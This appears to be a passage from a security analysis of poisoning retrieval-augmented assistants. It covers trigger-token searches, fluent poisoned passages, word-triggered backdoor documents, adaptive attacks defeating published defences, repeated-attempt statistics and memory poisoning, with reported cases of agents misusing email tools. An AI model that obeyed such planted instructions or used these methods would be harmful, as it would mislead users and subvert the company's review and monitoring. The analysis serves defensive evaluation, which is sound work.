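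One search took at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model. This cost about $0.21 per target question on two commercial services, and at most $0.76 on the most expensive service tested. With three openly available models, a search took 1.6 to 7.6 minutes on a single graphics processor. The invented customer with $500 for experiments could pay for more than 2,300 searches at the lower price, far more than there are common refund questions.

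With triggers of five to ten tokens, the planted text almost always ranked in the top five results in seven of the 11 corpora. MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder: even with about 15 tokens, the retrieval rate was typically above 80% and only sometimes 90%. The abstract's claim of near-100% retrieval across all the benchmarks is therefore too strong. Repeating the question, as in *PoisonedRAG*, got the text retrieved only about 20% of the time on ArguAna. Chang and colleagues also tested eight embedding models, but only on the finance corpus. The retrieval rate was 100% with seven of them and 90% with OpenAI's.

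None of the failed attempts touches the victim's system. The attacker can make all 150,000 calls between one night's indexing and the next, and the company then sees a single new ticket. A limit of 200 questions a day doesn't slow the search, because the attacker isn't querying the assistant. The provider of the embedding service could notice a customer who embeds thousands of near-identical texts, but an attacker who runs an open model at home leaves no record with anyone. So David C's suggestion that an attacker's failures might warn the defender early doesn't help at this stage. The company may at most see the attacker ask one question afterwards to check whether the ticket ranked.

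The attacker may be able to change the instruction without searching for a new trigger. When Chang and colleagues put a trigger designed for one attack fragment in front of other fragments, the similarity to the question rose in every case, for instance from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76. Whether 0.76 is enough for retrieval depends on s_k(q).

### What the mathematical guarantee assumes

Chang and colleagues prove that their search finds a nearly optimal trigger with high probability, in a number of batches that grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The proof assumes that the score is linear, meaning that it is a sum with one term for each position in the trigger:

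f(x_1, ..., x_n) = f_1(x_1) + ... + f_n(x_n)

Under this assumption, a token's contribution may depend on its position but not on the other tokens. Real embedding models don't meet the assumption exactly, because how they represent each token depends on its neighbours. Even a model that averaged fixed token vectors would violate it, because the cosine divides by the length of the combined vector, which depends on all the tokens. Chang and colleagues justify the assumption as an approximation by noting that many models pool their tokens and are not very sensitive to word order.

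Their tests partly support this. When they scattered a finished trigger's tokens at random through the planted text, retrieval stayed at 80% or more on five of the eight models. It fell to 22% on Contriever, a widely studied open retriever, and to 6% on OpenAI's model. On at least those two models, a token's effect depends heavily on its position.

Even if the score were perfectly linear, the theorem would not guarantee retrieval, because it compares the trigger with the best possible trigger of the same length, not with the genuine passages. If even the best ten tokens score below s_k(q), no search will get the text retrieved. The retrieval experiments provide the evidence that the attack works, and the theorem helps explain why so few calls are enough.

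### Corpus competition

Chang and colleagues found that s_k(q), which they call the corpus competition level, predicted the attack's success better than corpus size or document length. In NFCorpus, a medical corpus with 36,000 documents, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64 to the question, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for questions on which the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those on which it failed. The number of documents did not predict success, as FEVER, a fact-checking corpus with 5.4 million documents, was as vulnerable as NFCorpus. Document length made no notable difference either.

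This follows from the inequality, because only the k best genuine passages set the threshold. Adding a million documents about unrelated subjects doesn't change it, but adding five more good answers to the same question can raise it considerably.

In Qian's experiments, 86.4% of planted documents reached the top ten in a corpus of 100,000 passages, but only 74.2% did so among 21 million. This seems to contradict the finding about size, but the two studies differ in design. Chang and colleagues compared corpora on different subjects, where differences in relevance can outweigh the effect of size. Qian kept the subject matter much the same and enlarged the corpus with more of Wikipedia. Adding genuine passages to a corpus can never lower s_k(q), and some of the new ones will be relevant. Even so, making the corpus about 210 times larger reduced the share of planted documents reaching the top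 ten by only 12 percentage points.

The support assistant is therefore better protected on some questions than on others. Dozens of manuals and old tickets may explain how to get a refund, while only one paragraph covers the seal on a discontinued pump. An attacker who can choose the question will target the one about the seal. The company can look for poorly covered questions by running typical questions against a test copy of its index and recording the score of the k-th passage, as long as it compares only scores from the same embedding model.

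Filling the gaps with correct documents also makes planted text less effective after retrieval. Chen and colleagues tested one planted document while increasing the number of documents with the correct answer from one to five. The planted document reached the top five less often, and when it did, it still succeeded 63.0% of the time, down from 78.3%.

### Guessing the question

Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's question. Paraphrasing the question weakened the attack by less than ten percentage points on most corpora, so the attacker may not need the exact wording, but must still know roughly what someone will ask.

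*MIRAGE* replaces this knowledge with guesses. It starts with a genuine document, such as a medical article or a financial report, whose facts the attacker wants to falsify. A language model lists the facts and writes questions that six kinds of reader, from a novice to an expert analyst, might ask about them. It then writes a false version of the document that includes some of these questions, and revises it repeatedly using scores from a stand-in retriever and a stand-in language model that the attacker runs locally.

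Chen and colleagues tested the finished documents with the datasets' own questions, which they had not used at any earlier stage. For attacks on a single fact, the planted document reached the top five results for 75.7% of questions on the biomedical corpus, 99.7% on a financial corpus and 100% on a corpus about recent events. Multiplying these figures by the success rates after retrieval gives overall success rates of 59%, 96% and 75%.

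The attack became much weaker when one planted document had to answer questions about everything in the original. Overall success fell to 16–19% on the three corpora. On recent events, the planted document still reached the top five for 89.7% of questions, but it misled the model in only 17.5% of those cases.

These attackers know which document holds the answers and that someone will ask about it, but they don't know the questions. This is a plausible assumption for a support assistant, because an attacker can guess without a query log that customers will ask about refunds, and the partner's manuals may be public. Guessing what staff will ask about an internal matter is harder.

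### Guessing the embedding model

An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model the company uses can tune the planted text on another model and hope it also works on the company's. Chang and colleagues tested every pairing of their eight models on the finance corpus, with very uneven results. Triggers tuned on one Qwen model worked well on others in the family. Triggers tuned on OpenAI's model reached the top five in 74% of cases on average across all eight models, but triggers tuned on the other seven reached the top five on OpenAI's model for only 0% to 30% of questions. The reported values for individual pairs are all multiples of ten, so they may rest on few questions, and small differences between pairs mean little.

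Fluent passages seem to transfer to other retrievers better than strings of tokens do. Qian tuned documents on Contriever and tested them on five other retrievers, including two commercial embedding models. On average, 64.7% of the documents reached the top ten, compared with 84.6% on Contriever. *MIRAGE* documents tuned with an OpenAI model reached the top five for 75.1% of questions on BGE-m3, an open model from a different developer. Chen and colleagues suggest that their documents capture the subject of the questions rather than the quirks of one model, which would explain why they transfer better than token triggers. But the studies used different questions and values of k, so their results aren't directly comparable.

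Keeping the embedding model's name secret would therefore hinder an attacker who relies on a token trigger, especially if the company uses a model like OpenAI's. It would protect less against an attacker who writes a plausible page. It would also do less to delay a patient attacker, who can plant one ticket tuned for each likely model and see which affects a reply.

### Splitting and reranking

Most of these experiments treat each planted text as one unit and rank it only by its embedding. Many deployed systems also split documents, as the support assistant's nightly job does, and rerank what the retriever returns. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it can estimate more precisely whether the passage answers the question. Nie and colleagues tested three earlier attacks, including *PoisonedRAG*, on three datasets and six language models. The attacks succeeded in about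 84–96% of cases without splitting and reranking, and in 12–37% with both.

Part of the reason is that splitting breaks up text that an attacker tuned as a whole. Nie and colleagues measure the loss with a signal retention rate, the score of the best piece divided by the score of the whole document. When they cut documents into pieces of 128 characters, the median rate for the three attacks was between 0.30 and 0.34. Pieces needed a rate of about 0.70 for the reranker to promote them reliably.

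Nie and colleagues overcame this protection by designing an attack for the full pipeline. They wrote planted documents in which each passage makes sense alone and states the false answer, tuned them for several ways of splitting, and included a reranker's scores in the search. The success rate rose to 89–96%. It stayed above 80% when the system split documents into 128-character pieces, and above 70% when the system computed embeddings from the whole document before splitting it.

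The effect of reranking alone is less clear, because the main comparison turns on splitting and reranking together. When Qian added only a reranker to a system that stored short passages, the share of planted documents in the top ten fell from 84.6% to 73.2%. Larger rerankers lowered it to about 68%. Those documents were fluent and on topic, so a reranker was less likely to rank them low.

Chang and colleagues did not test their triggers with rerankers or with hybrid retrieval, which combines embeddings with keyword search. A reranker may well reject ten strange tokens followed by an instruction to answer "Yes", but none of these studies measured this. Splitting documents into passages is unlikely to stop such a text on its own, because a trigger and a brief instruction in a customer ticket can fit into a single passage. Splitting affects a planted forty-page manual more, but the attacker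 can repeat the claim throughout the manual.

### Text that reads normally

A reader would quickly spot the strings that Zhong and colleagues produced, and an automatic perplexity check would flag them. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and is low for ordinary prose. Qian reports an average perplexity of 28.4 for genuine passages from Natural Questions, 847 for the strings and 413 for *PoisonedRAG* texts.

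*SilentRetrieval* keeps perplexity down to 32.4. Qian starts from the genuine passage that ranks first for the target question and changes several tokens at a time, guided by the retriever's parameters, while rejecting versions whose perplexity is too high. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the style of the passage. When the sentence was added without first changing any tokens, only 38.2% of the documents stayed in the top ten, because the addition changes the embedding of the whole passage. With the token changes, 84.6% reached the top ten. Of all the planted documents, 57.5% led the model to endorse the false answer.

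Ten annotators flagged 14.7% of these documents as suspicious, against 7.3% of genuine ones. The difference was not statistically significant with 150 documents of each kind (p ≈ 0.064), but that is weak evidence that readers can't tell them apart, and Qian doesn't claim that they can't. The attacker in this study also has the exact question, the retriever's parameters and a copy of the best genuine passage, which a customer would not have. *MIRAGE* produces fluent documents without the exact question or the retriever's parameters, but they are retrieved less often on some corpora.

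Making the planted text fluent is worth the effort only where a person or program checks it. If the nightly job indexes customer tickets without review, a ticket that begins with ten meaningless tokens ranks as well as a fluent one. The same tokens in a partner manual that the partner's own staff consult could get the manual removed within a day.

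## What repeated attempts do to a measured attack success rate

Suppose a test report tells the company that 1% of planted instructions made the support assistant send an e-mail it should not have sent. That figure describes single attempts, but the customer in the threat model can file new tickets every day for 90 days. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. It follows that

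P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100. If a better defence cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same odds, such as 693 instead of 69 for a 50% chance. The chance of at least one success still approaches 100% as long as the chance per attempt stays above zero and nobody stops the attacker.

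The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. It overstates the risk if some targets resist every attempt, and understates it if the attacker learns from failures.

### When some targets never yield

A published success rate is usually an average over many targets. A target here is one task combined with one thing the attacker wants done, such as a question about refunds and an e-mail to a false address. Suppose that half the targets resist every attempt and the other half yield to 2% of attempts. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each target the attacker has breached only

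½ × (1 − 0.98^100) ≈ 43%

of them, compared with 63% under the simple formula. The share can never pass 50%, however long the attacker continues.

Differences between targets always push the result in this direction. With 100 attempts, raising p from 0 to 1% adds 63 percentage points to the chance of a breach, while raising it from 1% to 2% adds only 23. The average chance of a breach is therefore lower when half the targets have a p of 0 and half have a p of 2% than when all of them have a p of 1%.

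The average number of successes stays the same, at one per target after 100 attempts. The average rate is therefore enough to estimate harm that adds up with each success, but if the attacker needs to succeed only once, the company also needs to know how the successes are spread across targets.

The 43% also assumes that the attacker has only one target. An attacker who spreads 100 attempts evenly over ten such targets has about a 62% chance of breaching at least one, if each target is equally likely to be weak or strong regardless of the others. The strong targets therefore hardly reduce the chance of success for an attacker who doesn't mind which target they breach.

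### What developers' results look like

Some developers now publish both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of targets that an attacker breaches at least once. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests before release, Anthropic (July 2026) describes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios by Shade, an attack tool made by the security company Gray Swan. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but they breached 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, Shade would have breached about 27.

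The contrast was greater when the model operated a graphical interface. The success rate was almost the same, 0.54%, but all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. That works out to about 15 successes in 200 attempts on that scenario and none in 2,600 attempts on the other 13.

The table below compares several published results with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt success rate. The tests differ too much to rank the models.

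| Model and test | Source | Success per attempt | Attempts per target | Targets breached, measured | Targets breached, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| The same | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | Anthropic | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
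| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | Anthropic | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | Anthropic | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | Anthropic | 0.54% | 200 | 7% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Anthropic | 3.70% | 10 | 8.5% | 31% |

The figures are for models without additional safeguards, except that GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on its public service, which may include some. The older results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 system card. For Opus 4.5, the formula's estimate is nearly right after 10 attempts but far too high after 100. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate to a long campaign will probably overstate the number of targets breached, unless the attacker improves along the way.

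In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, reported tests of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against agents. The average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% when it made 25 attempts at each task instead of one. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%.

The IPI ("indirect prompt injection") benchmark makes results from different companies easier to compare. Gray Swan built it with several developers and the UK and US government institutes for AI testing. It contains 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition and that worked on several models. On this benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5, so the choice of model can matter more than the number of attempts. But the attacks are fixed,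 so the benchmark doesn't test an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

Other developers have published less. According to VentureBeat's comparison of system cards, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking, and Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no figure. If OpenAI's scores are one minus the attack success rate, that rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Even then, the scores don't show whether the attacks succeeded against a few targets or many. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included.

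A test that allows many attempts may still report the success rate per attack. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Its lowest result was for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, where 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The share of environments that the attacker breached at least once could be much higher.

The success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios breached can move in opposite directions. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5 on the coding scenarios with probes, which check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The probes lowered the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios breached rose from 8 to 11. The rise may be due to chance, but a buyer who saw only the attempt success rates would have assumed that fewer scenarios were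 at risk.

### What a clean test record allows

Shade failed 200 times in each of the 27 coding scenarios that it never breached. These failures don't prove that the scenarios are unbreachable, because an attacker with a small chance of success on each attempt would also often fail many times in a row.

To find out how large that chance could be, one can look for the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

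(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this upper limit at 95% confidence the rule of three. If 200 attempts in any one scenario all fail, the true rate there could still be up to about 1.5%. If the company runs 300 attacks against its assistant and none succeeds, the true rate could still be 1%. By the first formula, an attacker who succeeds at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

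The company can also work backwards from the claim it wants to make. If it wants to limit the customer's chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts to 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.057%. Showing that would take about 5,300 tests without a single success. If the customer files five tickets a day, and so makes 450 attempts, the number of tests rises to about 26,000, and few companies will run that many realistic tests by hand.

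The tests must also be independent. Three hundred tests might be ten attack texts run 30 times each. If each text either always works or never does, the company has in effect tested only ten attacks, and the upper limit on the share of attacks that would work is 26%.

In one of the best results in the Opus 5 card, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The model was protected by auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If all 1,290 attempts are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.23% of attempts. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the other results suggest, it is safer to count scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 2.3%. This is a large improvement on the 11 scenarios breached without the safeguards, but it doesn't rule out occasional successful attacks.

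Both limits also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. The rule of three works for a random sample from a fixed population, such as light bulbs taken from a production line, but an attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. If a customer finds a kind of wording that no tester tried, the 300 clean tests put no limit on how often that wording works.

### How attackers learn between attempts

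An attacker can find such wording by trial and error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.) describes most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by how the system responds, selects the most promising and updates the method for producing the next batch. Either a person or a program can carry out these steps.

With learning, each attempt has its own probability p_t, and the formula becomes

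P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n)

where p_t is the chance that attempt t succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is 0.1% for each of the first ten attempts and doubles after every ten. After 70 attempts, the attacker has succeeded at least once with a probability of 73%. Without learning, the probability would be 7%.

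Nasr and colleagues applied the loop to 12 published defences, using attacks from four families:

- gradient-based methods, which use the model's parameters to work out which changes to the text would help
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding its better attempts
- search, in which a language model rewrites earlier candidates and a program keeps a varied collection of the best
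- people, more than 500 of whom took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes

Attacks chosen to suit each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Some of the defences were designed to stop users from getting harmful content from a model, and the others were designed to stop prompt injection.

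The difference is clearest for two simple defences against injection, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Participants in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

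Training a model to resist known attacks was no more effective. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, but the search raised that rate to 96%. Of four separate detectors, which screen text for injections, three let through more than 90% of attacks, but the fourth, PIGuard, held the success rate to 71%.

MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this design and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret would have given only limited protection.

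The success rate rose from 1% to 95% because the search made both more attempts and better ones. Progress during the search suggests that the attempts did get better. Against Data Sentinel, a defence that hides a secret key in a test prompt, the trained attacker at first failed almost every time, then found a few texts that partly worked and refined them quickly. Against other defences, it improved more gradually. A defender therefore can't assume that an attacker who has failed for weeks will keep failing.

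In a selected set of scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all of them. The participants did not know which defences they faced, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a failed automated attack is weak evidence of security. But they chose 12 recent defences, mostly academic, and did not try to rank them, so their results don't predict the attack success rate for the company's own assistant.

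### Ten rounds against web agents

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) allowed an attacker at most ten rounds against each combination of web page and defence. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page that an agent visits for its user. The pop-up looks like an ordinary notice, but its button leads to a download or to a page that the attacker controls. After each failure, a language model revised the pop-up using the defence's explanation of its decision. If the defence was only a change to the agent's prompt, the model used the agent's response instead.

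The adapted attacks targeted two kinds of agent, both built on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One sees only screenshots of the page, and the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and input fields. Averaged over all defences, the attacks achieved their final goal in about 92% of runs with both agents.

That average says less about learning than it seems to, because most of the defences had hardly reduced the fixed attack either. Without any defence, the fixed pop-ups had already succeeded in 92.0% of runs with the screenshot agent and 89.3% with the other. Learning shows its effect where the fixed attack had often failed:

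| Defence and agent | Fixed attack | After up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, agent with page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshot agent | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense, screenshot agent | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshot agent | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard looks for suspicious features in the screenshot, In-Context Defense gives the agent examples of cautious behaviour, and DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran each selected pop-up three more times after the search ended and based the right-hand column on those new runs. The column therefore measures how well the selected pop-up worked, which one success in ten tries could not show because it might have been luck.

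They also tried adapting the defence by training a detector on their own attack pages. The detector stopped all the original pop-ups, but it also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-up pages with one agent and 77% with the other. A support assistant that rejected genuine refund procedures at such a rate would be useless. The reported zero attack success rate is for the original pop-ups, so it doesn't show what ten further rounds against the new detector would achieve.

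### One attempt a night

All these attackers received an answer soon after every attempt, but the customer who plants tickets has to wait for the nightly index, and the reply may not reveal why a ticket failed. Anthropic calls the threat model in its own tests "deliberately permissive" for similar reasons. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment they attack, and that each repeated attempt increases the chance of detection.

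The wait alone provides limited protection. At one ticket a night, 100 attempts take 100 nights, which is more than three of the company's 30-day review cycles and slightly longer than the customer's 90 rounds. But the threat model allows five tickets a day, which reduces the time to 20 nights. An attacker with five accounts can submit 25 tickets a day and finish in four nights.

Filing tickets in parallel saves less time for an attacker who needs to learn from earlier attempts. The attacker has to write all the tickets in a night's batch before any produces a result, so filing 100 tickets over four nights leaves only three chances to revise the method, compared with 99 at one ticket a night. The attacker also has to aim the tickets at different questions, or they will compete with each other for places in the top-k results.

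Some attacks need few revisions, however. The ten rounds in the web-agent study would take ten nights. Reinforcement learning is slower. For each test case, Nasr and colleagues ran 160 attempts in 32 sessions of five, which would take 32 nights at five tickets a day.

The lack of detailed feedback is a greater obstacle than the wait. In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues gave the program the system's outputs and a score from 1 to 10 from a second language model. They explain that with only a record of success or failure, the method would have been little more than random search, because the program could not have recognised a near miss. When they attacked detectors, the program also received the detector's confidence score. The customer gets a reply in ordinary language, which may contain hints but no score. The 95% for Spotlighting therefore can't predict how often a customer who reads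 one reply a day would succeed.

Detection can be added to the arithmetic. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the company notices the attacker and shuts the account with probability d. An attacker who otherwise never gives up then succeeds before being shut out with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and failed attempts are never detected, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. A 1% chance of detection per failed attempt lowers the attacker's overall chance to 50%, and a 5% chance of detection lowers it to 17%. Even modest monitoring of failed attempts limits an attacker who has to rely on persistence. But if the company doesn't link the attacker's accounts, five accounts with a 17% chance each give the attacker about a 60% chance overall.

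### Rehearsing on a copy

The customer can avoid most of the wait by running the loop on a copy of the assistant and planting only the final text. The search for a trigger that gets the document retrieved already works this way. Controlling the model's response this way depends on how well a text that works on the copy also works on the real system.

In the web-agent study, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took pop-ups that had succeeded against the Qwen agents and tried them unchanged on agents built on two other models, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. The attacker had never queried the new agents, yet average success ranged from 84% to 95%, compared with 97–98% on the original agents. But each new agent ran behind the same defence as the one used for rehearsal, so the attacker's copy differed from the target only in its model.

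Anthropic's coding test is less encouraging for an attacker with an outdated copy. The Shade attacker, which had optimised its attacks on earlier models before trying them on the latest ones, succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5, compared with 7.03% on Opus 4.8. Attacks therefore do not carry over equally well to every new model, though the results don't show how much of the difference comes from a more robust model and how much from attacks that no longer fitted.

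An attacker can avoid this problem if the assistant runs on a commercial model that anyone can pay to use. The standing instructions, any filter between retrieval and the model, and the genuine passages are harder to copy, though ordinary questions to the assistant will bring up some of those passages.

Mistakes in the copy also make attempts dependent on each other, as described earlier. If the real system has a filter that the copy lacks, ten texts that passed the rehearsal may all fail for the same reason. A live attempt is then most useful as a check on the copy. The customer can plant one ticket for each likely filter, as for each likely embedding model, and use the results to improve the copy.

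Rehearsal also makes monitoring less effective, because it raises p before the first live attempt. If each failure has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds in 17% of cases. If rehearsal raises that chance to 20%, the attacker succeeds in 83% of cases, usually within five attempts. Nightly indexing would delay such an attacker by about a week.

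## How planted content waits, spreads and changes after it has been checked

A customer who has rehearsed an attack on a copy of the system has little need to guess again, but can still benefit from having more time. The customer can change a document after the company has checked it, or write one that the retriever returns only when somebody uses a particular word. The customer can also spread a false claim over several tickets that each look harmless, or get the assistant to copy the claim into its memory and replies, so that deleting the original no longer removes the effect. Limiting the number of attempts does little to prevent these attacks.

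### Changing a document after review

Suppose the company's staff review every public web page before they add its address to the index. On Monday a reviewer reads a page about pump maintenance and approves it. The nightly job fetches the page again each night, so on Tuesday it indexes whatever the owner has put there by then. The new text gets in without review because the system recorded approval of the address rather than of the text the reviewer read. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

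The precedent in machine learning is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024). Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images afresh, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace what the curators saw. The paper also describes false Wikipedia edits made just before a scheduled snapshot, which preserves them even if volunteers revert them minutes later. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as showing a way to plant documents in retrieval systems as well as training sets.

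Nightly indexing gives the attacker a new chance every night to get false content into the index, though it also corrects errors faster than updates to a training set do. A false edit that volunteers revert within the hour enters the index only if the nightly job fetches the page during that hour. If it does, the assistant repeats the false version until the next night.

A page's owner can time a change to follow a review, because the server log shows the reviewer's visits as well as the crawler's. If the company reviews each page every 30 days, an owner who changes the page at a random time has an average of 15 days until the next review, while one who changes it the evening after a review has almost 30. The owner can also send the crawler one version and human visitors another. Partners can likewise change their manuals without review if the company approves the partner's account instead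 of each revision.

The company can keep unreviewed changes out of the index by storing the text that the reviewer read, indexing that copy and treating every later change as a new document. Reviewers will then have to check a stream of trivial changes. Exempting small changes would let an attacker replace one e-mail address with another without review, though the company will be tempted to do it.

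### Waiting for a word in the question

*Phantom* describes a planted document that is not retrieved until a user's question contains a trigger, such as the name of a brand or celebrity. The attacker only has to choose a word that somebody will eventually use, and doesn't need to control the questions.

The planted passage has a part that wins retrieval, a part that overcomes the model's reluctance to comply, and an instruction. To write the first part, Chaudhari and colleagues take n questions without the trigger and search for tokens that minimise

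L = (1/n) Σ [ sim(p, q_j) − sim(p, q_j ∥ w) ]

where p is the planted passage, q_j is one of the questions, w is the trigger, ∥ joins the two, and sim compares the embeddings. Minimising the first term moves the passage away from ordinary questions, and minimising the whole expression also moves it towards the same questions with the trigger added. The search is necessary, because a passage that merely repeated the trigger never reached the top-k.

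They planted one document in MS MARCO, which has more than 8 million passages, and tested each trigger three times with 25 questions. When the retriever returned five passages per question, it missed the planted document for at most 10.7% of the questions that contained the trigger. Four open models then gave a hostile opinion of the named brand or person in 80–96% of cases. Attacks meant to make the models refuse to answer succeeded in 67–100% of cases, but the models refused 7–57% of the same questions without any attack, so the attack caused fewer refusals than its success rates suggest. In the test closest to the support assistant, a planted instruction made Llama 3 8B misuse an e-mail tool in 64% of cases.

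These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and in the main tests the attacker had the parameters of both the retriever and the model. The attack also worked without knowledge of the retriever on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about a user's own files. That demonstration used two triggers, so it gives no success rate.

Triggers make routine testing much less informative. Suppose the company runs 500 typical questions against its index every month, and the trigger occurs in one customer question out of 2,000. The chance that the test includes the trigger at all is

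1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 22%

However, if customers ask 1,000 questions a day, the word will appear in one about every other day, or about 45 times in the attacker's 90 rounds. An attacker could also choose the name of a pump that the manufacturer will launch next spring, since no test question will contain that name before then.

An attacker may not need the tuned tokens, which a perplexity filter might catch. A false page about the seal on a discontinued pump has a natural trigger in questions about that seal, which hardly anyone asks. The company has to inspect the documents to find such a page, since sample questions will rarely retrieve it.

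### One claim in several documents

Inspecting documents one at a time fails if no single document contains the whole attack. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) divide support for a false answer among five documents, each a paragraph of about 120 words that is by default about 80% harmless. One document stresses details that make the false answer plausible, another links the question to related ideas, a third blurs the difference between the true and false answers, a fourth presents the falsehood as background knowledge, and the fifth states it briefly.

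They tested 100 questions from each of two datasets in 108 configurations, which differed in the dataset, retriever, value of k, arrangement of databases and language model. A regression then estimated what each choice added to or subtracted from the attack success rate on average:

| Change | Effect on attack success rate |
|---|---|
| k of 5 instead of 2 | +7.6 percentage points |
| A second, clean copy of the database | −8.4 |
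| Poisoning the second copy as well | +11.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
| A retriever that follows links between documents instead of matching keywords | −6.4 |

A second database therefore helps only while it stays clean. If the attacker poisons both, the combined effect is 2.6 points higher than with a single poisoned database. A larger k also helps the attacker here, because it lets more of the five documents into the prompt together. In the *MIRAGE* experiments with a single planted document, raising k hardly changed the overall success rate.

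Pereira and colleagues also report that their documents look much less suspicious than those of a direct attack, but they designed the measure themselves, and it favours that result. It gives a sentence up to 100 points for suspicious features, 45 of them for naming the false answer, so documents written to avoid naming it will score low almost by definition. The scores don't show whether an independent filter or a careful reader would miss these documents.

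A patient attacker can make planted tickets harder to connect by filing one a week, spread across five accounts. A reviewer who reads only the latest night's tickets never sees two of them together. To catch the pattern, the company would have to compare each new ticket with everything already indexed on the same subject and decide whether matching tickets agree because they are right or because one person wrote them all.

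### From the corpus into memory

So far, the company could undo the damage by finding and deleting every planted document. Suppose it now lets the assistant save notes on solved cases and consult them later. The assistant reads the false refund page, solves a case and saves the address in a note. When the company deletes the page a week later, the note remains and looks like a record of the assistant's own experience.

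Microsoft (2026) calls it memory poisoning when an outsider gets unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* presents a proof of concept in which an indirect prompt injection in outside content writes to the long-term memory of an Amazon Bedrock agent.

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint contrasted attacks that persist in an AI agent's memory with ordinary injections, which end with the session. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes Forcepoint's work as a threat model in which an assistant reads hidden text on a web page and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. The false fact might be a vendor, a support contact or a security rule, according to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*. TechRadar also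 reports that the attack has been shown to work on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but this does not establish how often it succeeds.

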